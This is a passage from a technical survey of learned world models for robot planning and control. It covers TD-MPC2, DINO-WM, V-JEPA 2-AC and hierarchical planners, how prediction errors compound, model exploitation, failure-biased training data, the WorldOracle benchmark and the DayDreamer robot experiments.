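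Contact creates flat regions like the one in the example, and long rollouts can make gradients explode, as can also happen when Dreamer trains its actor. Learned models add another difficulty. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out that training a model to predict the next state accurately does not ensure that its derivatives are well behaved. The paper proposes adversarial training, which alters the recorded inputs in the direction that most increases the model's error and then trains the model on the altered inputs. This made the planning cost smoother and widened the basin around the best plan.

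*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) describes a planner that adjusts the intermediate states as well as the actions. The paper reports that, using the model's derivatives with respect to those states, the optimiser could alter a state slightly to make the model predict the goal, without finding actions that would lead there. The planner therefore blocks these derivatives and keeps only those with respect to the actions.

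### TD-MPC2: a latent state for predicting reward

TD-MPC2 learns a latent state that is useful for predicting reward, without reconstructing images. Leaving out the constant weights of the three terms, its world model minimises

L = Σₜ ρᵗ { ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − sg(zₜ₊₁)‖² + CE(r̂ₜ, rₜ) + CE(q̂ₜ, qₜ) }

Here zₜ₊₁ is the encoding of the next real observation, sg is the stop-gradient, and CE is the cross-entropy between a predicted distribution and its target. The terms train the model to predict the next latent state, the reward r and the value q. The factor ρ = 0.5 gives later steps less weight. The standard latent state has 512 numbers, in groups of eight that each sum to 1. Hansen and colleagues found this normalisation essential for stable training.

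The planner looks only three steps ahead and adds a learned value for everything after that:

J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(z₃, a₃)

Q serves the same purpose as Dreamer's critic at the end of an imagined rollout. The planner uses a form of MPPI that keeps the best 64 of 512 action sequences in each of six rounds. A learned policy supplies 24 of the 512 sequences, and each search starts from the previous plan, shifted by one step. Choosing each action requires about 9,200 one-step predictions, but the networks are small, so each prediction takes little compute.

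Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks with a single configuration. It outperformed DreamerV3, the original TD-MPC and SAC, a widely used model-free method, in all four groups of tasks. In the hardest manipulation task, picking up any of 74 objects, it succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the others failed to learn. In most tasks, the agent received joint and object positions instead of images. On ten image-based tasks, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 performed about equally well.

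A 317-million-parameter version of TD-MPC2 learned 80 tasks from recordings and scored an average of 70.6 out of 100, compared with 16.0 for a model with 1 million parameters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists reliable deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

### DINO-WM: a goal given as an image

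Unlike TD-MPC2, whose latent state depends on rewards, DINO-WM learns from recordings without rewards. Its encoder is a frozen copy of DINOv2, a vision network already trained to extract general image features. The encoder divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A transformer with about 19 million parameters learns to predict the next frame's patch features from recent frames and actions by minimising the squared error. At run time, the robot receives a picture of the desired scene, and CEM searches for actions that make the predicted features match those of the picture.

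Zhou, Pan and colleagues compared several world models on simulated tasks, always using MPC to choose actions. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

| World model | Maze | Two rooms with a door | Two-joint arm | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 |
| DINO-WM with one vector per image | 96 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| DreamerV3, trained without rewards | 100 | 100 | 64 | 30 |
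| TD-MPC2, trained without rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 were at a disadvantage because both normally learn from rewards. The second row is a fairer test of the latent state. Its features also come from DINOv2, but a single vector describes the whole image, and success on Push-T falls from 90% to 44%. Representing different parts of the image separately evidently helps with manipulation. However, the patches still form a holistic latent, as Dreamer 4's tokens do. A later method, Slot-MPC, searches with object slots instead.

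DINO-WM needed a lot of data for Push-T. It succeeded in 8% of trials after training on 200 recordings and in 92% after 18,500. With block shapes absent from its training data, it succeeded in only 34%. Planning was also slow, with a search over 100 sequences and ten rounds taking 53 seconds on one graphics processor.

A planner can fail because its search misses a good plan or because its cost function ranks a bad plan first. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) examined this in 96 episodes with DINO-WM. The standard CEM planner completed 62. A variant called iCEM, which among other changes returns the lowest-cost sequence found in any round, completed 71 with the same budget. A diagnostic test attributed 19 of iCEM's 25 failures to the search. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* instead attributes planning failures to the cost function. It argues that latent states contain information that the distance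 to the goal image doesn't use, but its strongest evidence comes from a single navigation task.

Better optimisers don't always help either. In *Skill-JEPA* (2026), which used another world model, iCEM and MPPI did worse than plain CEM on most tasks when searching over raw actions. Searching instead over skills, which are learned codes for short stretches of movement, raised the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of task and planner. Taking the best of the initial skill samples often worked as well as refining them over many rounds.

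### V-JEPA 2-AC: from internet video to real arms

The results so far come from simulation. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested a similar planner on physical robot arms. They first trained an encoder with 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video, without action data, by having it predict the features of hidden parts of each clip. Predicting features instead of pixels lets the network ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

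The team then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter transformer to predict the next frame's features from the action and the gripper's pose. This model, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned from less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, which included failures and had no reward or success labels. Its loss compares predicted and real features after one step and after two steps, where the second prediction builds on the first.

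At run time, CEM minimises the sum of absolute differences between the predicted features and those of a goal image. The robot executes one action and then plans again. The planner limits each movement to about 13 cm because the recordings contain few larger movements.

Assran and colleagues ran the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with one ordinary camera and no further training. In three reaching tests, the gripper came within 4 cm of its goal. The arms also grasped objects and carried them to new places. For these longer tasks, the researchers supplied three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final scene. The planner worked towards the first image for four steps, the second for ten, and the third for four. The researchers therefore did part of the planning themselves, since someone had to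 know in advance what a successful grasp would look like.

### ID-WM: proposing the intermediate goals

*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ID-WM, which generates its own intermediate goals for tasks that are too long for a single search. As the horizon grows, the number of possible action sequences increases exponentially, and prediction errors compound along the rollout.

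The system's high-level model is a diffusion model that takes the current state and a random noise vector and generates a state the robot could reach within 25 environment steps. The same noise always produces the same state, so the planner can treat the noise vector as a choice of where to go next. CEM searches for five noise vectors whose states lead towards the goal. A second CEM search, in a low-level model like DINO-WM's, finds the actions that take the robot to each of these states in turn.

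The high-level search could still exploit the model by choosing extreme noise values that produce impossible jumps. The planner therefore penalises any noise value above 2 in absolute value, since such values are rare in the Gaussian noise used for training. The penalty raised success rates.

The table compares the percentage of goals reached by ID-WM, single-level planning, and a behaviour-cloning policy that receives the goal as input. "Augmented" means that training also used shifted and rotated versions of the recordings.

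| Task | Single-level planning | Behaviour cloning | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 97 | 80 | 99 |
| Two rooms with a door | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Push-T, fixed goal | 19 | 100 | 100 |
| Push-T, random goals | 21 | 21 | 77 |
| Push-T, fixed goal, augmented | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Push-T, random goals, augmented | 10 | 15 | 100 |

Average success rises from 41% with single-level planning to 96% with ID-WM, the 135% relative gain the paper reports. Almost all of the gain comes from Push-T. In these tests, the models received the exact positions of the pusher and the block. With images instead, ID-WM reached 26% of random Push-T goals and the single-level planner reached none.

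Zhou, Wu and colleagues also gave the single-level planner three times as many replans, to match ID-WM's running time. Its success on random goals rose only from 21% to 28%. They conclude that the single-level planner is limited by compounding error rather than too little search. But each search still used 300 samples, which may be too few for sequences of 25 model steps.

The benefit of a hierarchy also depends on its design. In *HWM PLDM*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues present HWM, which searches over compressed sequences of actions instead of reachable states. With images, HWM reached 96% of goals 25 steps away, compared with 90% for ID-WM, but only 14% of goals 75 steps away, compared with 50% for ID-WM. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a search over latent subgoals to another pretrained world model and found that a hierarchy does not automatically improve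 performance.

### World action models

Other systems generate actions and a predicted future together. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) describes them as world action models. Unlike a standard VLA, a world action model predicts the images that should follow as well as the actions.

Earlier systems often generated a video of the task, then worked out which actions would produce it. However, the video may show something no action could cause. Zhou, Pan and colleagues found that one such system, AVDC, generated realistic images but sometimes changed the scene impossibly within a single time step.

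*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduced DreamZero, which generates video and actions in a single process. DreamZero builds on a 14-billion-parameter video generator. It is trained with flow matching, which Dreamer 4 also uses, to generate both outputs from the preceding frames, the instruction and the robot's joint readings. After the robot carries out a group of actions, the real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so errors in the generated video do not build up.

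According to *Action Images* (2026), DreamZero generalises well to tasks it was not trained on and transfers between robots. The basic method generates a future that fits the instruction rather than comparing many candidate actions as MPC does, so it has no separate step for rejecting a poor plan. *Action Images* criticises DreamZero's separate action module for leaving much of the video model's knowledge unused, and instead draws the actions as images.

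### Planning at run time or training a policy first

A trained policy usually reacts faster than a search in a learned model. In tests with exact positions, ID-WM took 53 seconds of computation to reach a goal, while HIQL, a policy trained by offline reinforcement learning, took 5.6 seconds. The behaviour-cloning policy took 73 seconds because it generates actions by diffusion, so a policy's speed also depends on its network. Both of the slower methods would be too slow for an arm that has to catch a rolling block.

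Planning has a clearer advantage when goals change. The behaviour-cloning policy matched ID-WM on the fixed Push-T goal, but on random goals it scored 21% to ID-WM's 77%. A policy can receive the goal as an input, but it still needs training on similar goals. Training can, however, produce shorter routes than search. In the medium maze, HIQL's successful routes averaged 34 steps and ID-WM's averaged 164. HIQL had learned the value of each position, while ID-WM's search only minimised the distance between the end of its plan and the goal.

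Model error also affects the two approaches differently. A planner that picks the best of 9,000 predicted outcomes may pick the one the model has most overestimated, but it soon gets a new observation and can correct its course, unless the mistake is irreversible, such as knocking the block off the table. A policy trained in imagination carries the model's errors in its parameters, and new observations do not remove them without further training.

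TD-MPC2 combines the approaches by using a learned policy to generate action sequences for the planner to compare. Hansen and colleagues also tried to make the planner more cautious by subtracting a penalty from each plan's score based on how much the model's several value functions disagreed, which they tend to do in unfamiliar situations. A small penalty raised the average score over 80 tasks from 56.5 to 62.0, but a penalty ten times as large lowered it to 44.1.

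## Why imagined rollouts go wrong and how the errors are measured

A planner uses predicted results to choose actions, and a policy trained in imagination learns from predicted results. Both depend on faithful rollouts, which match what the same actions would have caused in the real environment. Even a model that predicts single steps accurately can produce unfaithful rollouts, because each prediction starts from the previous one and small errors can build up.

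### How small errors grow

Suppose a world model predicts the position of the red block, and each prediction adds an error of at most e. Let f be the real dynamics and f̂ the model's. The same actions lead to the real state sₜ and the predicted state ŝₜ, and the error is the distance between them, δₜ = |ŝₜ − sₜ|. One more step gives

δₜ₊₁ = |f̂(ŝₜ) − f(sₜ)| ≤ |f̂(ŝₜ) − f(ŝₜ)| + |f(ŝₜ) − f(sₜ)| ≤ e + Lδₜ

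The e is the new mistake, and Lδₜ is the old error carried forward. L, the Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Starting from no error, the total is at most e after one step, e + Le after two, and e + Le + L²e after three. After T steps, the sum is

δ_T ≤ e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply eT when L = 1. With e = 0.5 mm, the bound gives these errors in millimetres:

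| L | 5 steps | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 25 |
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 16 | 580 |

Halving e would halve every number in the table. Reducing L from 1.1 to 1 cuts the 50-step error by more than 95%.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the bound for random dynamics too. They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. In their version, L can be the Lipschitz constant of the real dynamics or of the model, whichever is smaller. The bound is a worst case that a deterministic linear system can reach, but in most rollouts some errors point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

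The same paper shows that, for a fixed policy, the error in a state's value is at most

γKe / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL)]

where K limits how fast the reward changes with the state. This holds only if γL is below 1. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 and L = 1.1, the product is about 1.10, so the theorem sets no limit on the error.

### Why contact makes L large

A block sliding freely has an L of about 1, since a block that starts 1 mm further left also ends about 1 mm further left. But if the gripper closes 1 mm too far left, it may catch the block's corner and tip it, leaving it 5 cm from where a clean grasp would have put it, which means an L of at least 50 for that step. Even one moderate contact can account for most of a rollout's error bound. If L is 10 at the eighth of 15 steps and 1 at all the others, the bound rises from 7.5 mm to 39 mm.

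Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, isolated this effect by simulating a cube thrown onto the ground and varying only the stiffness of the contact. When a corner lands first, a tiny shift in the cube's centre of mass determines which way it tips. With noisy measurements, some prediction error is therefore unavoidable, and even the exact simulator's error grew with stiffness. But the networks' training error grew nearly twice as fast. With ample data, the gap between training and test error disappeared for soft contact but not for stiff contact.

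The researchers attribute part of the problem to neural networks' tendency to fit the smoothest curve through their data. On impact, velocity changes almost instantly, but a smooth curve spreads the change over a wider range of states. A smooth model has a small L, so its errors grow slowly, but it makes a large new error at the moment of contact. Real objects are probably harder to predict than these cubes, because even at the stiffest setting the 10 cm cube sank an average of 12 mm into the ground.

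*ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) learns the distance between two bodies, which changes smoothly, and computes the sudden change in motion from the laws of contact instead of fitting it directly. After training on 60 seconds of real data, it predicted realistic impacts and sticking. The method needs the scene to be described as separate bodies, which a holistic latent does not provide. An object-centric latent might, although its parts would still have to change abruptly when two blocks touch.

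### Model exploitation

Prediction errors do more damage when a planner or a learning algorithm selects the actions with the highest predicted return. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true return of 0.5, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction will be about 0.82 on average. With only ten plans, it would be about 0.65. The planner picks a plan whose return the model overestimates, even though the model doesn't overestimate plans in general, and searching more plans makes the overestimate larger.

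Reinforcement learning can exploit a model in the same way over many updates, as it did in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment. *WoVR* (2026) warns that some systems for training VLAs on imagined rollouts treat the world model as an ordinary simulator and take no specific measures to prevent such exploitation.

A policy can exploit errors in a learned reward as well as errors in learned dynamics. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained only on the judgments of a pretrained vision-language model. In a nut-assembly task, the model gave rewards before the robot had finished. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

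*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by how a model ranks policies. Let J(π) be the real return of policy π and Ĵ(π) its return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

For the set of all policies, including those that change over time, the paper proves that a model avoids every such reversal only if it ranks the policies exactly as reality does or if every policy has the same return. A similar result holds for many smaller sets. The theorem does not establish how large a reversal is or whether training will find it. The paper also derives a horizon within which a planner is safe under a looser definition that tolerates small reversals.

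### Prediction error and control

World models usually learn by minimising prediction error, but a robot needs them to rank actions correctly. Researchers call this difference objective mismatch. Suppose two grasps succeed 60% and 50% of the time. A model that predicts 90% and 80% is off by 30 points on each grasp but still ranks them correctly, while one that predicts 54% and 56% is off by only 6 points on each but ranks the worse grasp first.

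Pixel losses make the mismatch worse when the important object is small. A 10-by-10-pixel block fills 0.6% of a 128-by-128 image. Suppose its colour differs from the table's by 0.5 in every channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that erases the block but is otherwise correct has a mean squared error of 0.0061 × 0.25, or about 0.0015. A model that puts the block in the right place but makes the whole image 0.05 too bright has an error of 0.0025. The first model has the lower loss, even though a robot could plan a grasp only with the second.

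### Missing data and the bias toward success

A world model is least reliable in situations that its training data barely cover. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter model, largely following Dreamer 4's recipe, on 200 simulated tasks. They found three kinds of failure, and all three were concentrated where data were sparse:

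- The tokenizer reconstructs an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one, for example by drawing the walls of a different maze.
- The dynamics model ignores the action and predicts a typical future.
- The rollout shows an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

Failures are the most common gap in robot data, because people mostly record successful demonstrations. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple proof of why this matters. If the data contain only one action for each situation, a model that predicts the outcome from the situation alone can fit the data as well as any model that also uses the action. For example, if every recording of a gripper above the red block ends with a lift, nothing in the data shows that closing the gripper caused it. A trained network may still learn the connection by generalising from other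 situations, but its training does not require it to.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, tested 12 configurations of world models for this bias. They took commands that had led to success and altered them in one of six ways, such as weakening the grip, releasing the object early or overshooting it. They then measured how often the predicted video showed the expected failure. Vision-language models judged the videos and agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time. Some results were:

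| Model | Tasks completed with normal commands (%) | Failures preserved with altered commands (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| The same, after further training on the GR-1 robot | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| The same, after further training on the GR-1 robot | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni, given text instructions | 100.0 | 35.9 |
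| Wan 2.1, given text instructions | 58.0 | 87.2 |

Further training, mostly on successes, made the smaller DreamDojo model much better at completing tasks but halved its score on failures. The larger model did even worse on failures. Wan 2.1's high score is harder to interpret, because a model that often fails with normal commands will also show many failures with altered ones.

MiraBench assumes that the altered commands would fail. Xu and colleagues checked this by running altered commands in a simulator, and in one group of tasks 1,196 of 1,680 sequences still succeeded. Some of their alterations were mild, so the proportion may not apply to MiraBench, but some of the predicted successes that MiraBench counts as errors may be correct.

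The verified failures provide firmer evidence. Xu and colleagues used 484 of them to test Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts actions, future images and the value of the outcome. The model gave the failed sequences an average value of 0.601 and their successful counterparts 0.603, so its value estimates barely distinguished the two.

### Shorter rollouts and penalties for uncertainty

The error bound is a reason to keep rollouts short. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts short rollouts from states recorded in the real environment and trains a policy on the results. Dreamer also starts its rollouts from recorded experience. With L = 1.1 and e = 0.5 mm, three rollouts of five steps would each end with an error of at most 3.1 mm, while the error in a single 15-step rollout could reach 16 mm.

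Short rollouts from recorded states only help if the robot has already visited useful starting states. A robot that has never held the red block has no recorded state from which to practise placing it. Short rollouts also rely on the critic to estimate all rewards after the rollout ends, and the critic learns partly from the same imperfect model.

A second approach is to discourage the policy from going where the model is unreliable. Researchers often train an ensemble, which is a group of models that start from different random weights. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that disagreement among them is a warning that they may be extrapolating beyond their data. MOPO, a method that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for learning from fixed recordings, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

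r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, a predicted reward of 1 falls to 0.9 if u is 0.2, and to −0.5 if u is 3.

The penalty works only if the models disagree where they are wrong, as they often do near contact. In a one-dimensional test by Parmar and colleagues, networks trained on a stiff impact varied about four times as much as networks trained on a soft one. But models trained on the same successful demonstrations could all wrongly predict that a weak grip will hold, and the penalty would then stay small. The weight λ also needs tuning, as the similar penalty in TD-MPC2 did, because too large a penalty prevents the robot from trying anything new.

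Hansen and Wang estimate uncertainty from a single model in three ways. They decode a predicted latent state into an image, encode it again and measure how much the state has changed. They also measure how much the predicted frame shifts during the later denoising steps, and how much predictions vary when generation starts from different noise. They divide each measure by the typical amount of motion in the scene, because fast movement raises all three. On about 9,000 unseen sequences of 24 frames, all three measures tracked the actual rollout error. However, variation between samples can be a misleading sign of error because it is also high when the future really is uncertain, such as when a tall block could fall either way.

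They then used these measures to decide which data to collect. The program imagines several trajectories, executes the one with the highest predicted error and trains on the result. With 50 real trajectories, the model adapted to an unfamiliar simulated environment nearly as well as it did with data collected by people. On a physical robot, seeking out poorly understood situations could be dangerous.

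Rebalancing existing data is safer. The 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of Hansen and Wang's data, while the 20 with the fewest, mainly short manipulation tasks, supplied 0.7%. Sampling every task equally reduced all three error measures. In the cube experiments, however, stiff contact remained hard to predict even with ample data, which suggests that Hansen and Wang go too far in concluding that hallucination is inherently a problem of data coverage.

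### Training on the model's own predictions

Dreamer 4 prepares its model for flawed inputs by adding noise to earlier frames. Training can also feed the model's own predictions back to it and compare the results with the recording, as V-JEPA 2-AC does for two steps.

Training on longer sequences of predictions could strengthen the model's bias toward predicting success near contact. Suppose the predicted gripper has drifted a centimetre to the left, far enough to miss the red block. The recording still shows a successful grasp, because the real gripper was in the right place. To match the recording, the model must learn to predict success even when the gripper is in the wrong position.

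*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) introduces a model that takes a real state and a sequence of actions and directly predicts the state several steps later, without feeding its own predictions back in. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, this was more accurate than chaining one-step predictions. However, the model has to learn predictions for action sequences of every length, and the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with length.

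### Adding failures to the data

To train a released model to predict failures, Xu and colleagues' method, CureWM, starts with a successful demonstration and changes the commands from a chosen moment onward, in several ways and to varying degrees. The researchers run each altered sequence in a simulator or on a robot, record what happens, and fine-tune the model on both the failures and the remaining successes. The resulting data include cases where different actions from the same situation lead to different results, which ordinary demonstrations lack.

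On the 484 simulated failures, a version of Cosmos Policy fine-tuned only on the official data gave 80% of them a value above 0.5. CureWM reduced this to 30%, although the average across four training runs was 38%. The chance of ranking a random success above a random failure rose from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 74%. But the share of successful sequences that the model marked as failures also rose, from 31% to 38%.

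A low rate of false successes is not enough to show that a model can recognise failure, because the model may give low values to successes as well. In another group of tasks, LIBERO-10, Cosmos Policy gave a high value to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave a low value to more than 99% of successes. CureWM hardly changed this.

The team also tested the method with Ctrl-World, a model that generates video, on a physical Franka arm that had to pick up a cup and place it. In all 30 trials the commands led to failure, so predictions of success were wrong. A model fine-tuned only on successes made predictions closer to a successful result in 27 trials, compared with ten for CureWM. Three people judged the videos from the first 15 trials without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they classed eight videos as successful before the repair and none after it.

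How failures are collected may matter as much as how many there are. With 140 failures of each kind, altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the predicted values of successes and failures, while failures from a policy's own attempts produced a gap of 0.014. The test used the same kinds of alteration as the CureWM training data, so the comparison favored the altered demonstrations.

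Better predictions did not lead to better control. Average success in the simulated LIBERO tasks was 96.6% with CureWM and 96.8% with fine-tuning on the official data. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, training Cosmos Policy on failed grasps made its value estimates more sensitive to changes in action, but success at opening a drawer fell from 28 out of 30 attempts to 17. Cosmos Policy uses one network for actions and predictions, so training it on failures may have changed its actions as well as its value estimates. When the researchers excluded the failed actions from those the policy learned to imitate, the number of successes rose only to 20.

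### WorldOracle: comparing rollouts with real executions

The most direct test of a rollout is to run the same actions on a real robot. *GigaWorld-1* pairs more than 324,000 simulated rollouts with real executions to study which world models are reliable for evaluating policies. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that examines the rollouts themselves, including what happens to the objects. Each model receives the first image of a real recording and the complete sequence of actions, then generates the rest of the video without seeing another real frame.

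The benchmark contains 335 episodes, or nearly ten hours of recordings:

| Who or what acted | Episodes | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot G2 robot, controlled by a person | 100 | 119 seconds |
| AgiBot G2 robot, controlled by a policy | 60 | 23 seconds |
| YAM robot arms, controlled by a person | 75 | 123 seconds |
| Human hands | 100 | 125 seconds |

The tasks are picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening or closing drawers, although not every group includes all four. Each episode contains several attempts. In the recordings where people control the robot, about 40% of the attempts fail, so a model cannot score well by always predicting success. The data for adapting models to the AgiBot G2 also include about 20% failures.

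Four metrics compare each rollout with the real recording:

- **Physical state correctness** checks the result of each attempt, such as whether the fruit is in the basket. GPT-5.5 compares the predicted image with statements written from the real one.
- **Interaction spatial alignment** measures how far the arms and objects are from their real positions. It matches visual features between the two images and lowers the score when the match is uncertain. A typical displacement of up to 30 pixels gets full marks, and one of 150 pixels gets none.
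- **Key interaction area fidelity** compares the appearance of the arms and handled objects, ignoring the background.
- **Multi-view action coherence** checks whether the arms are in the right place in all three camera views, for models that generate them.

To validate the metrics, Duan and colleagues showed 119 people pairs of predictions alongside the real recording. In 88% to 93% of comparisons, the prediction that people judged better also scored better on the metrics. When the researchers strongly blurred the arm and fruit in real images, the fidelity score fell from 100 to 44, but it stayed at 100 when they blurred only the background. An ordinary whole-image measure would have penalised the background blur too.

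The next table gives the results for the AgiBot G2 under human control. In each cell, the first number covers the first 30 seconds and the second covers the whole episode. All scores are out of 100, and the average covers the three metrics shown.

| Model | Physical state | Spatial alignment | Area fidelity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 / 60.3 | 81.4 / 73.5 | 67.6 / 56.2 | 73.9 / 63.3 |
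| IRASim | 55.6 / 42.1 | 54.0 / 37.6 | 38.0 / 25.5 | 49.2 / 35.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 / 38.3 | 57.1 / 29.4 | 40.5 / 23.5 | 49.6 / 30.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 / 38.0 | 54.0 / 18.1 | 44.4 / 25.2 | 50.6 / 27.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 / 33.4 | 67.4 / 25.3 | 41.4 / 21.1 | 54.0 / 26.6 |

Every model got worse over time, but at different rates. Cosmos 3 came second over 30 seconds and last over the full episode. A short test would therefore have been a poor guide to which model to use for long rollouts.

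GE-Sim 2.0 followed the arms' movements much better than it predicted their effects. Over full episodes, it scored 73.5 for spatial alignment and 97.0 for multi-view coherence, but only 60.3 for physical correctness. In one example from the benchmark, the predicted arm moved almost correctly but left open a drawer that the real robot had closed. When a policy controlled the robot, IRASim scored far lower than GE-Sim 2.0 for alignment (51.6 against 78.7) but slightly higher for physical correctness (62.2 against 57.0), though the difference in correctness is within the margin of error.

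Even these correctness scores may overstate how well the models predict. The statements for the fruit task cover every fruit whose position is clear, including those the robot hasn't touched. If one of three fruits moves, a model that predicts no movement can still get two statements right. A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean the model predicted 60% of attempts correctly.

On the YAM arms, GE-Sim 2.0 and Ctrl-World had lower average scores than on the AgiBot G2, while the other three models had higher ones. Cosmos 3, the only model tested on both robots and human hands, did worst on hands:

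| Model | YAM robot arms | Human hands |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 65.8 / 51.2 | – |
| Cosmos 3 | 59.2 / 37.8 | 34.5 / 17.0 |
| DreamDojo | 53.8 / 32.0 | – |
| IRASim | 52.1 / 40.8 | – |
| Ctrl-World | 48.6 / 26.2 | – |
| JointControlVideo | – | 44.4 / 29.4 |
| OSCAR | – | 42.7 / 27.6 |

The models trained on closely matched data for the AgiBot G2 and on less similar public data for YAM. For human hands, they trained on no data from the benchmark. These results therefore do not show that human hands are inherently harder to predict than robot arms.

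The benchmark also cannot show why GE-Sim 2.0 did best. The model receives the robot's commands as maps drawn onto the camera images, which may help it put the arms in the right place. But it also uses four earlier frames as context, while IRASim, DreamDojo and Cosmos 3 use one, and it had already trained on a similar robot, the AgiBot G1. The seven models also differ in architecture, training data and size, from 0.7 billion to 16 billion parameters. Duan and colleagues therefore treat the effect of the maps as a hypothesis.

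Comparing the arm and the objects within the same model avoids this problem. Over the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot G2, the spatial alignment scores were:

| Model | Robot arm | Handled objects |
|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 78.8 | 29.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 89.4 | 45.4 |

All seven models placed the arms or hands more accurately than the objects in every set of recordings. Some of this gap is expected, because the commands largely determine where the arm goes, while the model has to predict how the fruit or towel will respond. Small objects also contain fewer visual features to match, which may lower their scores. Still, the models do worst on the part of the scene that manipulation is meant to change. None of the seven divides its latent state into objects, so the benchmark doesn't test whether doing so would help.

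## Learned world models on physical robots

A policy trained in a world model can fail even when the model's video looks convincing. WorldOracle compares rollouts with recordings, and V-JEPA 2-AC chose actions for real robot arms by searching its model. Other researchers have trained policies on imagined rollouts and then run those policies on physical robots, which tests whether the rollouts were accurate in the ways that matter for the task.

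### DayDreamer

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) ran DreamerV2 on four physical robots, without simulators or demonstrations. All four started with untrained networks and used the same settings. One process trained the world model and the policy while another controlled the robot, so the robot did not have to stop for updates.

| Robot | Task | Real training time | Result | Model-free comparison |
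|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree A1, four-legged | Roll off its back, stand up and walk | 1 hour | Walked at the target speed | SAC learned only to roll over |
| UR5 arm | Move three balls between two bins | 8 hours | 2.5 balls per minute | Rainbow and PPO dropped balls back into the same bin |
| xArm, a low-cost arm | Move a soft object between two bins | 10 hours | 3.1 transfers per minute | Rainbow dropped the object back into the same bin |
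| Sphero Ollie, wheeled | Drive to a fixed point, using a camera overhead | 2 hours | Average distance from the goal was 0.15 of the area's size | DrQ-v2 did about as well |

The A1 rolled off its back within five minutes, learned to stand about 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. Wu and colleagues then knocked it over repeatedly with a pole. Within ten more minutes of training, it could withstand light pushes and roll back onto its feet after hard ones. It learned to do this because each fall added to the recordings used to train the model and policy. The xArm's performance collapsed when the morning sun fell across the scene, but further training returned it to its earlier level after about five hours.

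The robots needed some help. People moved the A1 when it reached the edge of the training area, and a filter smoothed its commands to protect the motors. A string tied the xArm's soft object to the gripper, which made the object less likely to get stuck in a corner. The published learning curve for the A1 comes from a single run.

The UR5 received 1 point for grasping a ball and 10 for releasing it in the other bin, and lost 1 for releasing it in the same bin. The robot could detect a grasp with its own sensors, because the gripper closed only partway when it had caught something. The reward did not depend on the ball's colour. When the researchers decoded some of the imagined rollouts into images, one showed a stationary orange ball turning green. The UR5 still learned its task, but an arm that has to pick out the red block could learn the wrong grasp from such a rollout.

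### Training a VLA inside a video model

DayDreamer's robots learned each task from nothing. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 start instead with a VLA that already succeeds some of the time, and improve it inside a video generator that takes robot actions as input. A typical loop has five steps:

1. Pretrain the video model on recordings from many robots and tasks.
2. Let the VLA attempt the task on the real robot, and fine-tune the video model on these attempts, including the failures.
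3. Give the VLA a real starting image. It outputs a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and the video model generates the frames that should follow. The VLA receives these frames as its next observation, and the cycle repeats.
4. Score the imagined rollouts and update the VLA by reinforcement learning.
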